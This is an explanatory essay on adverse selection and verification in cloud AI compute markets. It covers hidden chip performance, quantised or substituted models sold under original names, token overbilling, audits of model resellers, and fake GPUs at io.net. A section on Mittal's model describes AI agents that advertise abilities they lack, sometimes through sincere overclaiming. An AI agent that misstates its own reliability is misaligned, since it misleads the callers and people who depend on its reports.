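# Adverse selection and verification in markets for cloud AI compute

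## What a compute buyer pays for and cannot see

Cloud AI compute is computing power for training and running AI models that one firm owns and other firms use over a network. Most of it comes from specialised chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), housed by the thousands in data centres that few customers enter. Customers pay for an hour on a named chip or for text from a named model, and they largely take the seller's word that they received it. Economists have studied markets like this since George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. When buyers cannot tell good products from bad, they offer a price based on average quality, which gives sellers of better products a reason to leave the market. Economists call this adverse selection. Verification covers the tests, certificates and audits that might prevent it.

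*ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), a rating of GPU clouds from the research firm SemiAnalysis, counts 323 providers, up from 209 in the previous edition, and reviews 77 of them. It also reports that chip supply has "gone to zero", so a buyer who distrusts a provider has few alternatives.

### Forms of sale

In the simplest arrangement, a customer (the tenant) rents a chip, or a server holding eight of them, from its owner (the host), loads its own software and pays by the hour or the second. *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* (Downing, 2026) reports a price of $13,200 a month for four chips, or about $4.50 per chip-hour. But rental time is a poor measure of what the tenant gets. McDougall, Scott and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Agora*, ran eight language models on one server and found that their use of individual resources, such as memory bandwidth,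 differed by a factor of up to 45 at the same hourly rate. An hourly bill depends only on elapsed time, so a tenant can check it only against a clock.

Larger customers reserve whole clusters, often for years. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, reported a backlog of $66.8 billion at the end of 2025, mostly under committed contracts. It then had about 0.85 gigawatts of power in operation and 3.1 gigawatts under contract, which suggests that customers had reserved much capacity that was not yet running.

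Other buyers don't rent chips. They send text to a model through a programming interface (an API), and the provider charges by the token, a fragment of a word. This is usually cheaper than renting chips. The firm in Downing's story rented its four chips to run a DeepSeek model itself. The rental cost twice as much as its bill for Anthropic's Claude, and the setup could not beat DeepSeek's own list price. Running a model privately removes some of the uncertainty of buying tokens, but at that firm's scale it was more expensive.

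Finally, intermediaries resell both products. According to OpenRouter's *provider routing* documentation, the company sends a request for a named model to one of the providers that host it, chosen at random with weights that depend on measured price, speed and reliability. If the request fails, another provider gets it. Marketplaces do something similar with chips. For SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, reviewers rented two machines from GPU.net, a marketplace that advertised 42 providers, and found that the machines were in the data centres of two other companies.

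| Form of sale | What the buyer can observe | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chips by the hour | The name the chip reports; the speed of the buyer's own jobs; the model and precision, which the buyer chose | How the chip compares with others of the same name; the building; other users of the same hardware |
| Reserved cluster | The same, once the cluster is running | Before delivery, nearly everything, including which chips will arrive and how well the network joins them |
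| Model output by the token | The text, the delay, sometimes the probabilities of tokens | The chip, the model, its precision, the place, the other users, the provider's right to run the model |
| Resold access | Whatever the underlying product shows, plus what the intermediary discloses | All that the underlying product hides, and sometimes the identity of the firm doing the work |

### The hidden attributes

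Even when a provider names the chip truthfully, the buyer does not know exactly how fast it will run. *PRISM* (2025) timed the same matrix multiplications on between 2,944 and 6,808 nominally identical GPUs and found a spread of 1.64% to 14.04%, depending on the operation. Timings also varied by 0.98% to 6.46% when one GPU repeated one operation a thousand times. A buyer who times a job once therefore cannot tell whether a slow result is due to the chip or to normal variation between runs.

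The owner of a GPU fleet can find out which units are slow. According to *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025), a GPU's relative performance is consistent over time, so an operator who benchmarks the fleet once knows which units lag. *GEM* (2026) likewise found that the slowest and fastest devices it measured stayed the same as the size of the workload changed. Tenants could run the same benchmarks, but testing thousands of chips takes considerable work. Performance also depends on the system around the chips. SemiAnalysis' *h100 vs gb200 nvl72 training benchmarks* cites an older Google Cloud offering of Nvidia's H100 that trained one class of model 10% less efficiently than the market average, and another class 15% to 20% less efficiently.

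*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) ran a three-second program on 24 rented H200s and could generally tell each from the rest by its output, although repeated runs on one chip occasionally differed a lot. A tenant with direct access to the chip can therefore recognise one it has used before, but the test does not show whether the chip is a good one.

Buyers of tokens see much less. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer who sends prompts, receives text and must infer from the text which model wrote it. Some providers also return log probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each token, but four of the eleven services in the paper's March 2025 survey returned none. Providers decide how much of this information to expose, and several withdrew or restricted a related feature after researchers used it to reconstruct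 a model's full internal scores.

Where a buyer's work runs and who shares the hardware are hidden to varying degrees. GPU.net labelled its two machines "North America" and "Australia". The labels were accurate, since the machines were in Montreal and Melbourne, but too coarse for a customer whose contract or data-protection law names a country or an operator. Hosts may also divide one chip among several tenants, whose work then competes for the same memory and connections. A tenant concerned about security would want to know about this sharing. It is no easier to establish what a provider does with prompts. OpenRouter tags providers by data policy but describes the tags as its best knowledge, not a definitive source.

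The last hidden attribute is permission. A deployment is unauthorised if the law, the model's licensor, the host or the tenant's own management has not allowed it. A buyer cannot tell from a model's answers whether the firm had the right to serve that model.

### Why lower precision saves money

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and numerical precision is the amount of memory each one occupies. Most models run at 16 bits per weight. Quantisation rounds the weights to a coarser scale. Suppose a group of weights shares a step size of 0.1 and each has 4 bits, enough for sixteen levels. A weight of 0.2371 is then stored as the integer 2, which the chip converts back to 0.2. With 8 bits, the step can be sixteen times finer, and the same weight becomes 0.2375. The errors are small, but there are billions of them, and they can make answers worse on some prompts and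 not on others.

Rounding a model's weights saves the provider money first by reducing the memory they need. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, an example used by Cai and colleagues, has 405 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they take up 810 gigabytes. A server with eight 80-gigabyte H100s holds only 640, so the provider needs two servers. At 8 bits each, the weights take up 405 gigabytes and fit on one server, with room left for users' conversations. *cloud gpu rental prices comparison*, compiled by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, lists Amazon's price for such a server as $55.04 an hour. At that price, rounding saves a provider that rents its hardware about $55 an hour for each copy of the model.

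Storing weights at lower precision also speeds up text generation. A chip generating text spends most of its time fetching weights from memory while its arithmetic units sit idle, so halving the bytes per weight can nearly double the rate of output. The gain shrinks when the provider serves many users in one batch, because arithmetic then becomes the limit, unless the chip also calculates faster at low precision.

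None of this is improper if the buyer knows about it. Service is faithful when it matches what the provider advertised, so a 4-bit model sold as a 4-bit model qualifies. Substitution means serving a different model, or a more coarsely rounded copy, under the original name. OpenRouter lets customers filter providers by precision, and its list of levels runs from 4-bit integers to 32-bit numbers but also includes "unknown". The provider DeepInfra openly sells one Google model in more than one version.

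### Hidden quality and hidden choices

Adverse selection concerns quality that is fixed before the buyer and seller meet. *Adverse Selection with Quality Variance* (2026) gives the standard account, in which sellers know the quality of their own goods but buyers know only the market average, so the better sellers withdraw, and in the extreme case trade stops. This account fits a fleet of slow chips well. Its owner has the benchmarks, but the customer sees only "H100" on the price list, so the owner of a fast fleet earns no more per hour.

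Moral hazard is a hidden choice made after the deal. For example, a provider with no defect to conceal at signing might win a customer with a 16-bit model, then serve a 4-bit one overnight, when it expects nobody to be comparing answers.

A credence good is one whose quality the buyer cannot judge reliably even after using it. *The Graded Kilobyte* (Sarantinos, 2026), which proposes a commodity market in AI output, classes most model output as a credence good because customers often cannot tell subtly wrong code from correct code. "Most" is about right, since buyers can easily recognize some failures, such as gibberish or a program that does not run. The speed of a rented chip is not a credence quality, because the tenant learns it by using the chip. The term describes the good rather than anyone's conduct, and credence goods can suffer from both adverse selection and moral hazard.

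Signalling and screening are two responses that differ in who acts. In signalling, the informed side does something that would cost a bad seller more than a good one. A host with fast chips might offer a free week on the cluster it wants to lease. A host whose cluster will disappoint would mostly lose money on that offer. Publishing a test score can be a weaker signal. In the simulated market of *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), some AI systems of low true quality score well on outside accuracy tests, and their sellers have a strong incentive to disclose the result.

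In screening, the uninformed side acts, as when a buyer demands a benchmark before signing or a seller designs prices so that customers sort themselves. McDougall and colleagues model self-sorting when the host doesn't know how heavily each tenant will use the chip. An incumbent charges every tenant a flat hourly price *p*, while a rival charges *a* + *bθ*, where *θ* is the share of the chip's capacity the tenant uses. Tenants prefer the rival when *θ* < (*p* − *a*)/*b*. If the flat price is $4 and the rival charges $1 plus $6 times *θ*, everyone using less than half the chip's capacity leaves. The rival's screening therefore causes adverse selection for the incumbent, which keeps the heavy users, who draw more power and cost more to serve. This result is theoretical, not observed, and the effect is much weaker where a tenant has a whole machine to itself, because heavy use then costs the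 host little beyond electricity.

Adverse selection and moral hazard are harder to separate in practice. A provider might sign a one-year contract for a 16-bit model, serve it faithfully for two months, and then switch to a 4-bit copy. By the definitions, this is moral hazard. A perfect test in the first week would have correctly passed the provider.

The remedy depends on why the provider switched. If any provider would do the same once the customer was committed and had stopped checking, choosing a different one would not have helped, and the buyer needs continued checks, penalties or a right to leave. But perhaps only providers with thin margins or heavy debts would switch, and this one knew at signing that it was among them. Its willingness to degrade the service was then a fixed trait hidden from the buyer. Such providers can underbid honest rivals because they do not expect to bear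 the full cost of the service, so the market selects for them. The contract then involves both adverse selection and moral hazard. Testing the model in the first week would still not reveal the problem, but checking the bidder's finances or what its older customers now receive might.

It is also possible that nobody decided to cheat. Sarantinos points out that sellers inherit changes from their own suppliers, and Cai and colleagues note that a provider under heavy load may reroute requests to another version of a model. A reseller whose supplier switched in month three may know no more than its customer. Neither label fits that reseller well, although it did choose not to check.

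### The host's view of the tenant

The host knows little about what a tenant does with rented chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what the host can see, based on interviews with cloud companies and their privacy policies. The host knows what hardware the tenant rented and for how long, which the tenant can hardly falsify. It usually has data on power draw and network traffic, and some hosts record how busy each chip is. It also has names, addresses and payment details, though a determined customer can fake many of them. By design, the host does not normally inspect the code, the data or the model. It can probably tell a large training run from a large deployment, but it cannot tell which model a tenant has deployed or whether it is licensed.

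Unlike the buyer's ignorance, the host's is something tenants want. A company that puts its trade secrets on someone else's computer is paying partly for the owner not to look, so a host that learned more would be selling its honest customers a worse product. Attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the software loaded on it, is attractive because it might answer a narrow question without exposing everything else.

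A company that rents chips by the hour and sells tokens is both a tenant of its host and a provider to its customers. Neither the host nor the customers can see which model the company runs.

### Others who want to know

Licensors have an interest in who runs their models and what customers do with the output. OpenRouter, for instance, offers a filter for models whose licensors permit distillation, the training of another model on their output. The filter affects where a request is sent, but licensors cannot use it to see what happens to the output afterwards.

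Insurers need to know what they are covering. Sarantinos recalls that American fire insurers refused to cover buildings full of untested electrical wiring, and in 1894 founded Underwriters Laboratories to test it. An insurer asked to cover losses from a degraded AI service would face much the same difficulty, and a provider can change a model overnight, much faster than a building can be rewired.

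Lenders depend on the condition of the chips and the quality of the service, both of which are hidden from them. McDougall and colleagues cite a $500 billion data-centre financing package that Nvidia arranged in mid-2026 around a guarantee that ageing chips would keep resale value. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* describes tying its investment to long-term contracted demand. Those contracts count towards the company's backlog only if it meets its delivery and availability obligations, so a creditor who relies on them is exposed to service failures it cannot directly observe.

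Regulators look mainly at cloud customers. Heim and colleagues wanted hosts to verify customers' identities, keep records of large workloads and help enforce rules on the most capable models. But they noted that rules about which models may run are hard to enforce through hosts that cannot see which models are running. That difficulty remains even though their main American example, Executive Order 14110, has since been revoked.

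## How hidden quality can stop trade

Used cars differ in quality, and owners learn how good theirs are by driving them. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, built a general argument on this. Buyers cannot tell the cars apart, but they know the average quality of those on sale. All cars therefore sell at one price, which cannot exceed what the average car on sale is worth to a buyer. An owner who finds that price too low can keep the car.

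The owner of a good car then gets an offer based on average quality, and may turn it down. If they do, the average quality of the remaining cars is lower, buyers offer less, and the owner of the next-best car faces the same decision.

In Akerlof's extreme example, this continues until no market is left. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars below 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, so they are worth 0.75 to a buyer, less than the price. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then withdraw them. At any price *p*, the cars on offer are worth an average of only 0.75*p* to buyers. Autor (2004) shows the effect of raising the price in the lecture notes *Private Information, Adverse Selection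 and Market Failure*. Each extra dollar draws out better goods but raises the value of the average purchase by only 75 cents.

The market fails because only the owners can tell good cars from bad ones. If owners knew as little as buyers, the average car would be worth 1 to its owner and 1.5 to a buyer, and they could agree on a price in between.

### A numerical example for compute

Suppose providers sell the output of a named model by the million tokens. Faithful service costs $2.00 to supply and is worth $3.00 to the buyer. Degraded service, perhaps from a coarsely rounded copy of the model, costs $1.20 to supply but is worth only $1.00, because the buyer has to find and fix the wrong answers. Every provider offers the same quantity, and buyers care about average value, not risk.

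If 40% of providers are faithful, a million tokens from an unknown provider are worth 0.4 × $3.00 + 0.6 × $1.00 = $1.80 to a buyer. Faithful providers would lose 20 cents at that price, so they leave. Buyers then know that all the remaining service is degraded and offer at most $1.00, which is less than degraded service costs to provide. No trade takes place, even though faithful providers could supply for $2.00 what buyers value at $3.00.

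If 60% of providers are faithful, buyers will pay up to $2.20 per million tokens. Faithful providers then make a profit of up to 20 cents, so they stay in the market. Providers of degraded service make up to $1.00, even though their service is worth less to buyers than it costs to provide.

Write *V* and *C* for the value and cost of faithful service, *v* and *c* for those of degraded service, and *q* for the faithful share. Faithful providers stay if

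*qV* + (1 − *q*)*v* ≥ *C*, or equivalently *q* ≥ (*C* − *v*)/(*V* − *v*).

With these numbers the threshold is (2 − 1)/(3 − 1), or 50%. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), written for the Nobel prize that Akerlof shared, gives the same condition for good sellers to leave the market. In that version bad goods still sell, because they are worth more to buyers than to sellers. The compute market shuts down completely because *c* is greater than *v*.

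Buyers can't fix the 40% market by haggling. Only degraded providers would accept $1.50, for instance, so a buyer who gets that price should expect degraded service. Autor makes the general point that the quality on offer depends on the price. For the same reason, even the 60% market can stay shut if buyers initially expect only degraded service, because they will not offer the $2.00 needed to attract better providers.

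The loss from hidden quality is the reduction in surplus it causes, where surplus is value to the buyer minus cost to the provider. The amounts below are averages per million tokens of capacity across all providers.

| | 40% faithful | 60% faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Most a buyer will pay | $1.80 | $2.20 |
| What trades | Nothing | Everything |
| Surplus if only faithful service traded | $0.40 | $0.60 |
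| Actual surplus | $0.00 | $0.52 |
| Surplus lost | $0.40 | $0.08 |

Below the threshold, the market loses all the surplus from faithful service, *q*(*V* − *C*). Above it, the loss is the waste on degraded service, (1 − *q*)(*c* − *v*). As the share of faithful providers rises, the loss therefore grows until the share reaches the threshold, then drops. At 49% faithful the loss is 49 cents, and at 51% it is just under 10 cents. These figures hold each provider's capacity fixed. If faithful providers could expand to serve everyone, the loss from hidden quality in the 60% market would be 48 cents, because the buyers who now get degraded service could have had faithful service instead.

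Akerlof argued that the cost of dishonesty includes both the amount by which buyers are cheated and the honest business it drives out. In the 40% market nobody buys, so nobody is cheated, and a count of complaints about degraded service would miss the whole loss.

The 60% market has the opposite problem, too much trade. In *Too much investment*, de Meza and Webb (1987) found that lenders who cannot see all of a borrower's relevant characteristics may similarly finance more investment than is efficient. In their model, a higher interest rate corrects the excess. In the compute example, a comparable charge on tokens would backfire. Faithful providers earn at most 20 cents per million tokens, so a charge of 25 cents would drive them out and shut the market.

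### What providers know

A provider that deliberately swaps in a cheaper model knows it has done so, but a reseller may not know that its supplier made the switch. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) describes honest vendors that run the right weights but whose models behave differently because of the inference engine (the software that runs the model), the way requests are batched, or the low-level code that does the arithmetic. These vendors may also be unaware of the difference.

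Whether this softens Akerlof's result depends on how the faults affect costs. Suppose providers had to commit to a price before learning which kind of service they would supply. With a 40% chance of faithful service, their expected cost would be 0.4 × $2.00 + 0.6 × $1.20 = $1.52. Buyers would pay $1.80, so trade would go ahead with an average surplus of 28 cents. But an accidental fault may not lower the provider's costs, and if faulty service also costs $2.00, the $1.80 that buyers would pay is too little for trade to happen. A provider whose costs do fall by 80 cents per million tokens has strong evidence that something has changed.

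*Information and the Market for Lemons* (Levin, 2001) shows that trade can rise or fall when sellers are better informed. Buyers become warier, which lowers demand, but what sellers bring to market may also change. Better information for buyers increases trade as long as demand falls when the price rises.

### What buyers know

Buyers of tokens can check quality better than Akerlof's buyers could, because they can send a provider questions with known answers. A large customer can afford to send many. Akerlof's premise that buyers can't observe quality is still close to the truth for small customers and subtle changes. Cai and colleagues found that statistical tests on a model's text need many queries and fail to catch subtle substitutions.

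Prices could also reveal quality, if better providers charged more. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared providers serving the same open-weight models (models that anyone may download and host). The median rank correlation (where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one) was 0.05 between price and accuracy. Between price and delay it was −0.61, and it was negative in all 21 comparisons. Customers who pay more tend to get faster answers, but they can't count on getting more accurate ones. Providers' prices for the same model differed by as much as 8.8 times, but for a buyer worried about accuracy, the market works much like one with a single price. Sarantinos draws on credence-good theory to argue that buyers who cannot judge quality choose the expensive option. These figures suggest that doing so would not protect them from poor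 accuracy when choosing among providers of the same model.

Large customers often negotiate instead of taking a listed price, which may help keep hidden quality from stopping trade. In the model of *Decentralized Trade Mitigates the Lemons Problem* (2010), both high- and low-quality goods sell when trade is decentralised, although with delay. But a compute provider loses revenue during a delay, because it can't later sell the hours its chips spent idle.

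Buyers probably don't know the average quality either. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 330 people each made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine, either by themselves or by delegating to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some participants saw only the systems' names, so they had to learn from experience how common the bad ones were. They overestimated the number when three of the ten were bad and underestimated it when six or nine were, and their beliefs did not improve significantly over time.

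In the compute example, mistakes of this kind can close a healthy market or keep a bad one open. If 60% of providers are faithful but buyers believe 45% are, buyers will pay only $1.90 and the faithful providers leave. If 40% are faithful but buyers believe 55% are, buyers will pay up to $2.10 for service worth $1.80 on average. All providers then sell, and total surplus is 28 cents per million tokens instead of zero. But at $2.10, buyers lose 30 cents on average, and providers of degraded service take most of the gain. The participants were not professional buyers, and the experimenters kept the price fixed, so firms that track their own results may judge average quality better.

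The example also assumes that every buyer loses equally from degradation, which is unlikely. A customer who wants emails sorted might value degraded service at $1.50, so supplying it for $1.20 wastes nothing. If all buyers were like this, the threshold would fall from 50% to a third, and even the 40% market would stay open. He and colleagues found that the same provider can be nearly normal on one kind of task and very poor on another. Buyers with easy work therefore face less risk, but a test helps only if it resembles the work the buyer wants done.

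### Fixed and chosen quality

Akerlof's car owners cannot decide to make their cars worse. Compute providers can, and this does the most damage to the reassuring 60% case.

At any market price, a faithful provider can earn 80 cents more per million tokens by degrading its service. A provider with no scruples would do so if buyers would never notice. Every other faithful provider can make the same calculation, so the faithful share falls to zero and trade stops, whatever the starting share. The 60% market stays open only if something other than profit on the current sale keeps providers faithful.

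In *Endogenous Lemon Markets*, Lichtig and Weksler (2023) study a seller who makes hidden choices that affect the likely quality of an asset, privately learns how it turned out, and then decides whether to sell. They conclude that lemons markets should be expected under these conditions. *Machine Learning Model Trading with Verification under Information Asymmetry* (2026) studies sales of trained models, where the buyer orders a certain quality and the seller decides what to deliver. It finds that the seller always delivers the lowest quality when checking is cheap but ineffective.

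Buyers of tokens come back, often many times a day, and could punish a provider for poor quality by leaving, but only if they notice it. Akerlof counted this kind of retaliation among the remedies for hidden quality, noting that customers later buy less of a brand that has disappointed them.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pay for The Second-Best Service*, worked out how much a user can gain from repeat custom when providers secretly choose a model for each query. In their scheme, the user tries every provider, gives most of the remaining queries to the best performer, and drops it if its service falls below what the runner-up offered in the trial. The user rewards good behaviour with later queries, which nobody checks. Over a long series of queries, the user gets close to what the second-best provider would deliver honestly. If the best provider could give the user $1.00 of net benefit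 per million tokens and the runner-up 70 cents, the user would get about 70 cents. The researchers also proved that no rule can do substantially better if it gives providers a predictable best strategy.

That would be a good outcome for most buyers, but in this model the user learns the value of every answer when it arrives. Buyers of a credence good cannot reliably do that, so the guarantee is weakest for the purchases that most concern economists who build on Akerlof's work.

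Providers can also cheat on quantity. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that charging by the token gives them a financial incentive to misreport how many tokens the model used. A provider that charges $2.20 per million tokens and overstates the count by a quarter collects $2.75 for each million it actually produced.

Penalties could improve quality that a provider chooses. A large enough penalty could persuade a provider to put the original model back, though no penalty can make a slow chip fast.

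### Other uses for the chips

A car owner who refuses a low offer can keep driving the car, and a faithful provider that leaves the token market can rent out its chips by the hour. Suppose renting out the chips needed for a million tokens would earn it 30 cents more than its costs. It would then need $2.30 to stay in the token market, so buyers' $2.20 is no longer enough and the 60% market fails as well. The threshold rises to 65%.

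Providers of degraded service can also rent out their chips instead, but they have less to gain from it. A rounded model may need half as many chips for the same output, so its provider gives up perhaps 15 cents of rent, compared with 30 for a provider running the model faithfully. The chip shortage that SemiAnalysis reports makes renting out chips more attractive, which makes it easier for good providers to leave.

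Idle chips have the opposite effect. A provider that has already paid for its hardware will compare the price only with the costs it can still avoid. If it can avoid $1.40 of its $2.00 cost, it will keep selling at $1.80, even in the 40% market. But it would not buy new chips at that price, so faithful service might disappear over several years as hardware wears out, and a snapshot of the market would not reveal the decline.

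*Adverse Selection in Durable Goods Markets* makes a related objection to Akerlof, who assigned the cars to one group of traders. When people choose whether to own new or used cars, the used market never shuts down, and trade can be substantial even when buyers know far less than sellers. Some owners presumably sell good cars because they want newer ones. Evidence from car markets also suggests a milder problem than Akerlof's no-trade example. *Adverse Selection in the Wholesale Used Car Market* describes two earlier studies that found adverse selection only among older vehicles. A compute provider with spare capacity resembles the owner who wants a newer car, since its reason for selling is unrelated to poor quality. Such providers are probably rare while chips are in short supply.

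### AI agents that advertise their abilities

Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, applies Akerlof's argument to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks and can hire one another. An agent that needs a contract summarised can search a public registry for another agent that lists this skill. The listing has instructions for calling the agent but no information on how often it gets the answer right. An unreliable agent can publish the same listing as a reliable one at no cost.

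Callers in the model pay more for agents they believe to be reliable. Because providers can copy a listing at no cost, any listing that earned a higher payment would be imitated until it no longer indicated reliability. The only possible outcome is a pooling equilibrium, in which all agents look alike and callers treat each as average. Mittal then lets providers spend money on making their agents reliable, but none does, because a single provider's spending would not change what callers believe about it. Reliable agents also leave if they can earn more elsewhere than the payment for an average agent, as faithful compute providers do in the 40% market.

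A test can change this if it costs unreliable agents more to pass. Let *g* be the extra payment for being thought reliable, *h* the cost of the test to a reliable agent, and *e* the additional cost to an unreliable one. A separating equilibrium, in which callers can tell the two kinds apart, exists when

*h* ≤ *g* and *e* > *g* − *h*.

The test must be cheap enough for reliable agents to take, and its total cost to an unreliable agent, *h* + *e*, must exceed the agent's gain from passing, *g*. If the test is free for reliable agents (*h* = 0), the second condition becomes *e* > *g*. In the compute example, a provider of degraded service that passed as faithful could charge $3.00 and earn $1.80 per million tokens. The test would have to cost that provider more than $1.80 per million tokens and cost a faithful provider no more than $1.00.

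Mittal's paper is theoretical but includes a simulation in which reliable agents succeed 92% of the time and unreliable ones 55%, so *g* is 0.37. Half the providers invest in reliability at the start. Without tests, almost none do after a few rounds. With a test that costs pretenders 1.5 times *g*, the share settles at 58%. Mittal chose the success rates and did not query a language model, so the results illustrate the proofs but are not evidence about real agents. Mittal also notes that the remedy requires tasks with checkable answers and agents that keep the same identity long enough to build a record.

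Mittal describes the typical overclaim as sincere, made by an agent that is mistaken about its own ability. In the formal model, however, every provider knows whether its agent is reliable, and the cost of the test deters those who know theirs is not. A provider that wrongly believed in its agent would pay for the test and expect to pass. The cost would not deter that provider, so callers would be relying on the test to catch the agent's mistakes.

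## What buyers have actually received

A compute provider's service may disappoint because of deception, error or ordinary variation between machines. A deceptive provider knowingly supplies something other than what it sold. A provider that makes an error tries to supply what it advertised but gets the setup wrong. Machines also vary because no two chips of the same type run at exactly the same speed.

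A buyer who sees only a bad result can't tell what caused it. Suppose a company's coding assistant fails on one request in four. The provider may have substituted a cheaper model, or it may be running the right model with a software fault. If both would fail equally often, the failures aren't evidence for one explanation over the other, and further tests would only measure the failure rate more precisely. Similarly, a job that runs 10% slower than expected may be on a slow chip, or on one that the host has split between two tenants without telling them.

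The cause of degraded service hardly affects what the buyer should pay, but it affects what the provider is likely to do next. A deceptive provider saves money by degrading its service and so has an incentive to continue, whereas a provider with a software fault may be saving nothing and would probably welcome a bug report.

### Resellers and the models they claim to sell

Most of the evidence of deception concerns unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. Customers often use them because they want a discount or live in a country where the developers don't sell access. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for these services in the published code of papers from two 2024 research conferences. They then searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for other projects that used the same services, and repeated this until they found no new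 services. They found 17 services and 187 papers that used them, 116 of which were accepted by peer-reviewed venues. Individuals whose identities were unclear ran 15 of the services.

The researchers, most of them at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, tested eight models on each of three popular services. They used a fingerprinting tool, which compares a model's answers to set questions with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 tests, the closest match was not the model on sale. GPT-5 from two of the services most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. The third service charged 9% more than OpenAI for GPT-4o-mini, but the answers matched those of Qwen2.5-7B, another small open-weight model.

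Four of the 11 mismatches are odd if the motive was profit, because the endpoint matched a newer or larger model than the one sold. One endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5, for which OpenAI charges five times as much per token. A reseller paying OpenAI's prices would lose money on that swap, so the tool may have confused two closely related models. In a trial on endpoints whose identity the researchers knew, the tool wrongly flagged only 3% of honest cases, but the honest endpoints did not include GPT-5-mini.

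A correct fingerprint did not guarantee good service. Gemini-2.5-flash matched its fingerprint at all three resellers, yet its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 83.82% on Google's own service to about 37%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model but disabled or reduced its reasoning to save money. An overlooked setting could have the same effect. The three resellers' answers matched Google's almost equally often, between 49.57% and 49.65% of the time, which would fit a shared supplier or a shared default setting.

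The researchers treat a fingerprint match as evidence of which model is running, but not as proof. They use the phrase "deceptive model claim" for a mismatch between what a seller advertises and what the tests indicate, whether or not the operator intended it. They don't extend the results to the 14 services they didn't test.

Two later audits of resellers found problems at similar or lower rates. *KBF* (2026) flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms, mostly ones selling expensive proprietary models. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with the official services. Nine gave detectably different answers to knowledge questions for at least one model. Five also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. At one of the five, the researchers could check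 the account balance and found that they had been billed for the extra tokens. The reseller might have been adding long hidden instructions to each request or inflating the count.

Hosts of open-weight models did much better in *Forty Questions*, an audit by Parikh (2026). Parikh asked 96 endpoints on OpenRouter for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a sound", and 92 of them matched the advertised model. Of the other four, one was a clear substitution, in which a host served Google's Gemma 4 under the name of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and the model identified itself as Gemma 4. Parikh could not explain another mismatch, which was on the API of Mistral, the model's own developer.

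| Audit | What it tested | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Endpoints at three unofficial resellers | 11 of 24 |
| *KBF* | Endpoints on six reseller platforms | 7 of 28 |
| Wu and colleagues | Resellers of two proprietary models | 9 of 20 |
| Parikh | Endpoints for open-weight models on OpenRouter | 4 of 96 |

The audits used different tests, so small differences between these rates mean little, but the gap between resellers and open-weight hosts is large. One likely reason is that a host of an open-weight model can serve the real one without paying the developer for each token. To serve the real GPT-5, a reseller has to buy every token from OpenAI, so it can hardly undercut OpenAI's price for long unless it gets a discount or serves a different model.

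However, Parikh's result does not rule out coarser rounding. The test identifies which of 94 models an endpoint most resembles, and a rounded copy of the right model would probably still resemble the original. Of the 92 endpoints that matched, 18 gave measurably different answers from other hosts of the same model. Reasoning settings caused some of these differences. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of hosted models, found accuracy differences of 4 to 12 percentage points on maths and code between endpoints for the same model.

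### Fake chips at io.net

In 2024 people tried a much cruder deception on io.net, a company that pools chips from independent owners and rents them out. The company was offering rewards to suppliers, who also expected a share of its forthcoming cryptocurrency, so people had a reason to register chips they did not have. In April its chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, said that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*.

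Protos' *Solana project CEO says 'sybil attackers' gamed metric hoping for airdrop* reports that io.net's network had recently counted more than half a million machines. After running tests, the company called 120,000 of them verified, but people had gamed that number too. io.net finally settled on about 12,000 chips that were real, active and fit to join a cluster. Some of the fakes were virtual GPUs that bad actors were selling. Others were entries that attackers had used leaked user IDs to add to the network's public list.

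With a million fake chips connected, there is little doubt that the deception was intentional, although all the figures come from the company. The attackers targeted io.net's reward scheme, which rewarded suppliers for being connected, and a connection was much easier to fake than completed work. A customer who rented a fake chip would have noticed quickly, because it could not have run the job. The effort to block fakes also disrupted the network for honest suppliers, and Shadid warned that supply might be lower until they rejoined.

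### Faults in hosting Kimi models

The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so other firms can host them. Users complained that some hosts' versions were bad at tool calls, the structured requests a model writes to make other software do something, such as search a folder. In response, Moonshot released the *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which sends 4,000 requests to a host and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service.

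The verifier first measures whether the host's model calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's. *P* is the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made, and *R* is the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made. The score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only if both shares are high. Models answer with some randomness, so Moonshot's own service averaged only 84% over repeated runs, and Moonshot accepts any score above 80%. The verifier also measures the share of tool calls that follow the required format. The results below are for one version of the Kimi K2 model in November 2025.

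| Host or software | Agreement on when to call a tool | Calls in the correct format |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInfra, Fireworks, Infinigence, NovitaAI | At least 80% | 100% |
| SiliconFlow, Chutes | At least 80% | 97% to 99.8% |
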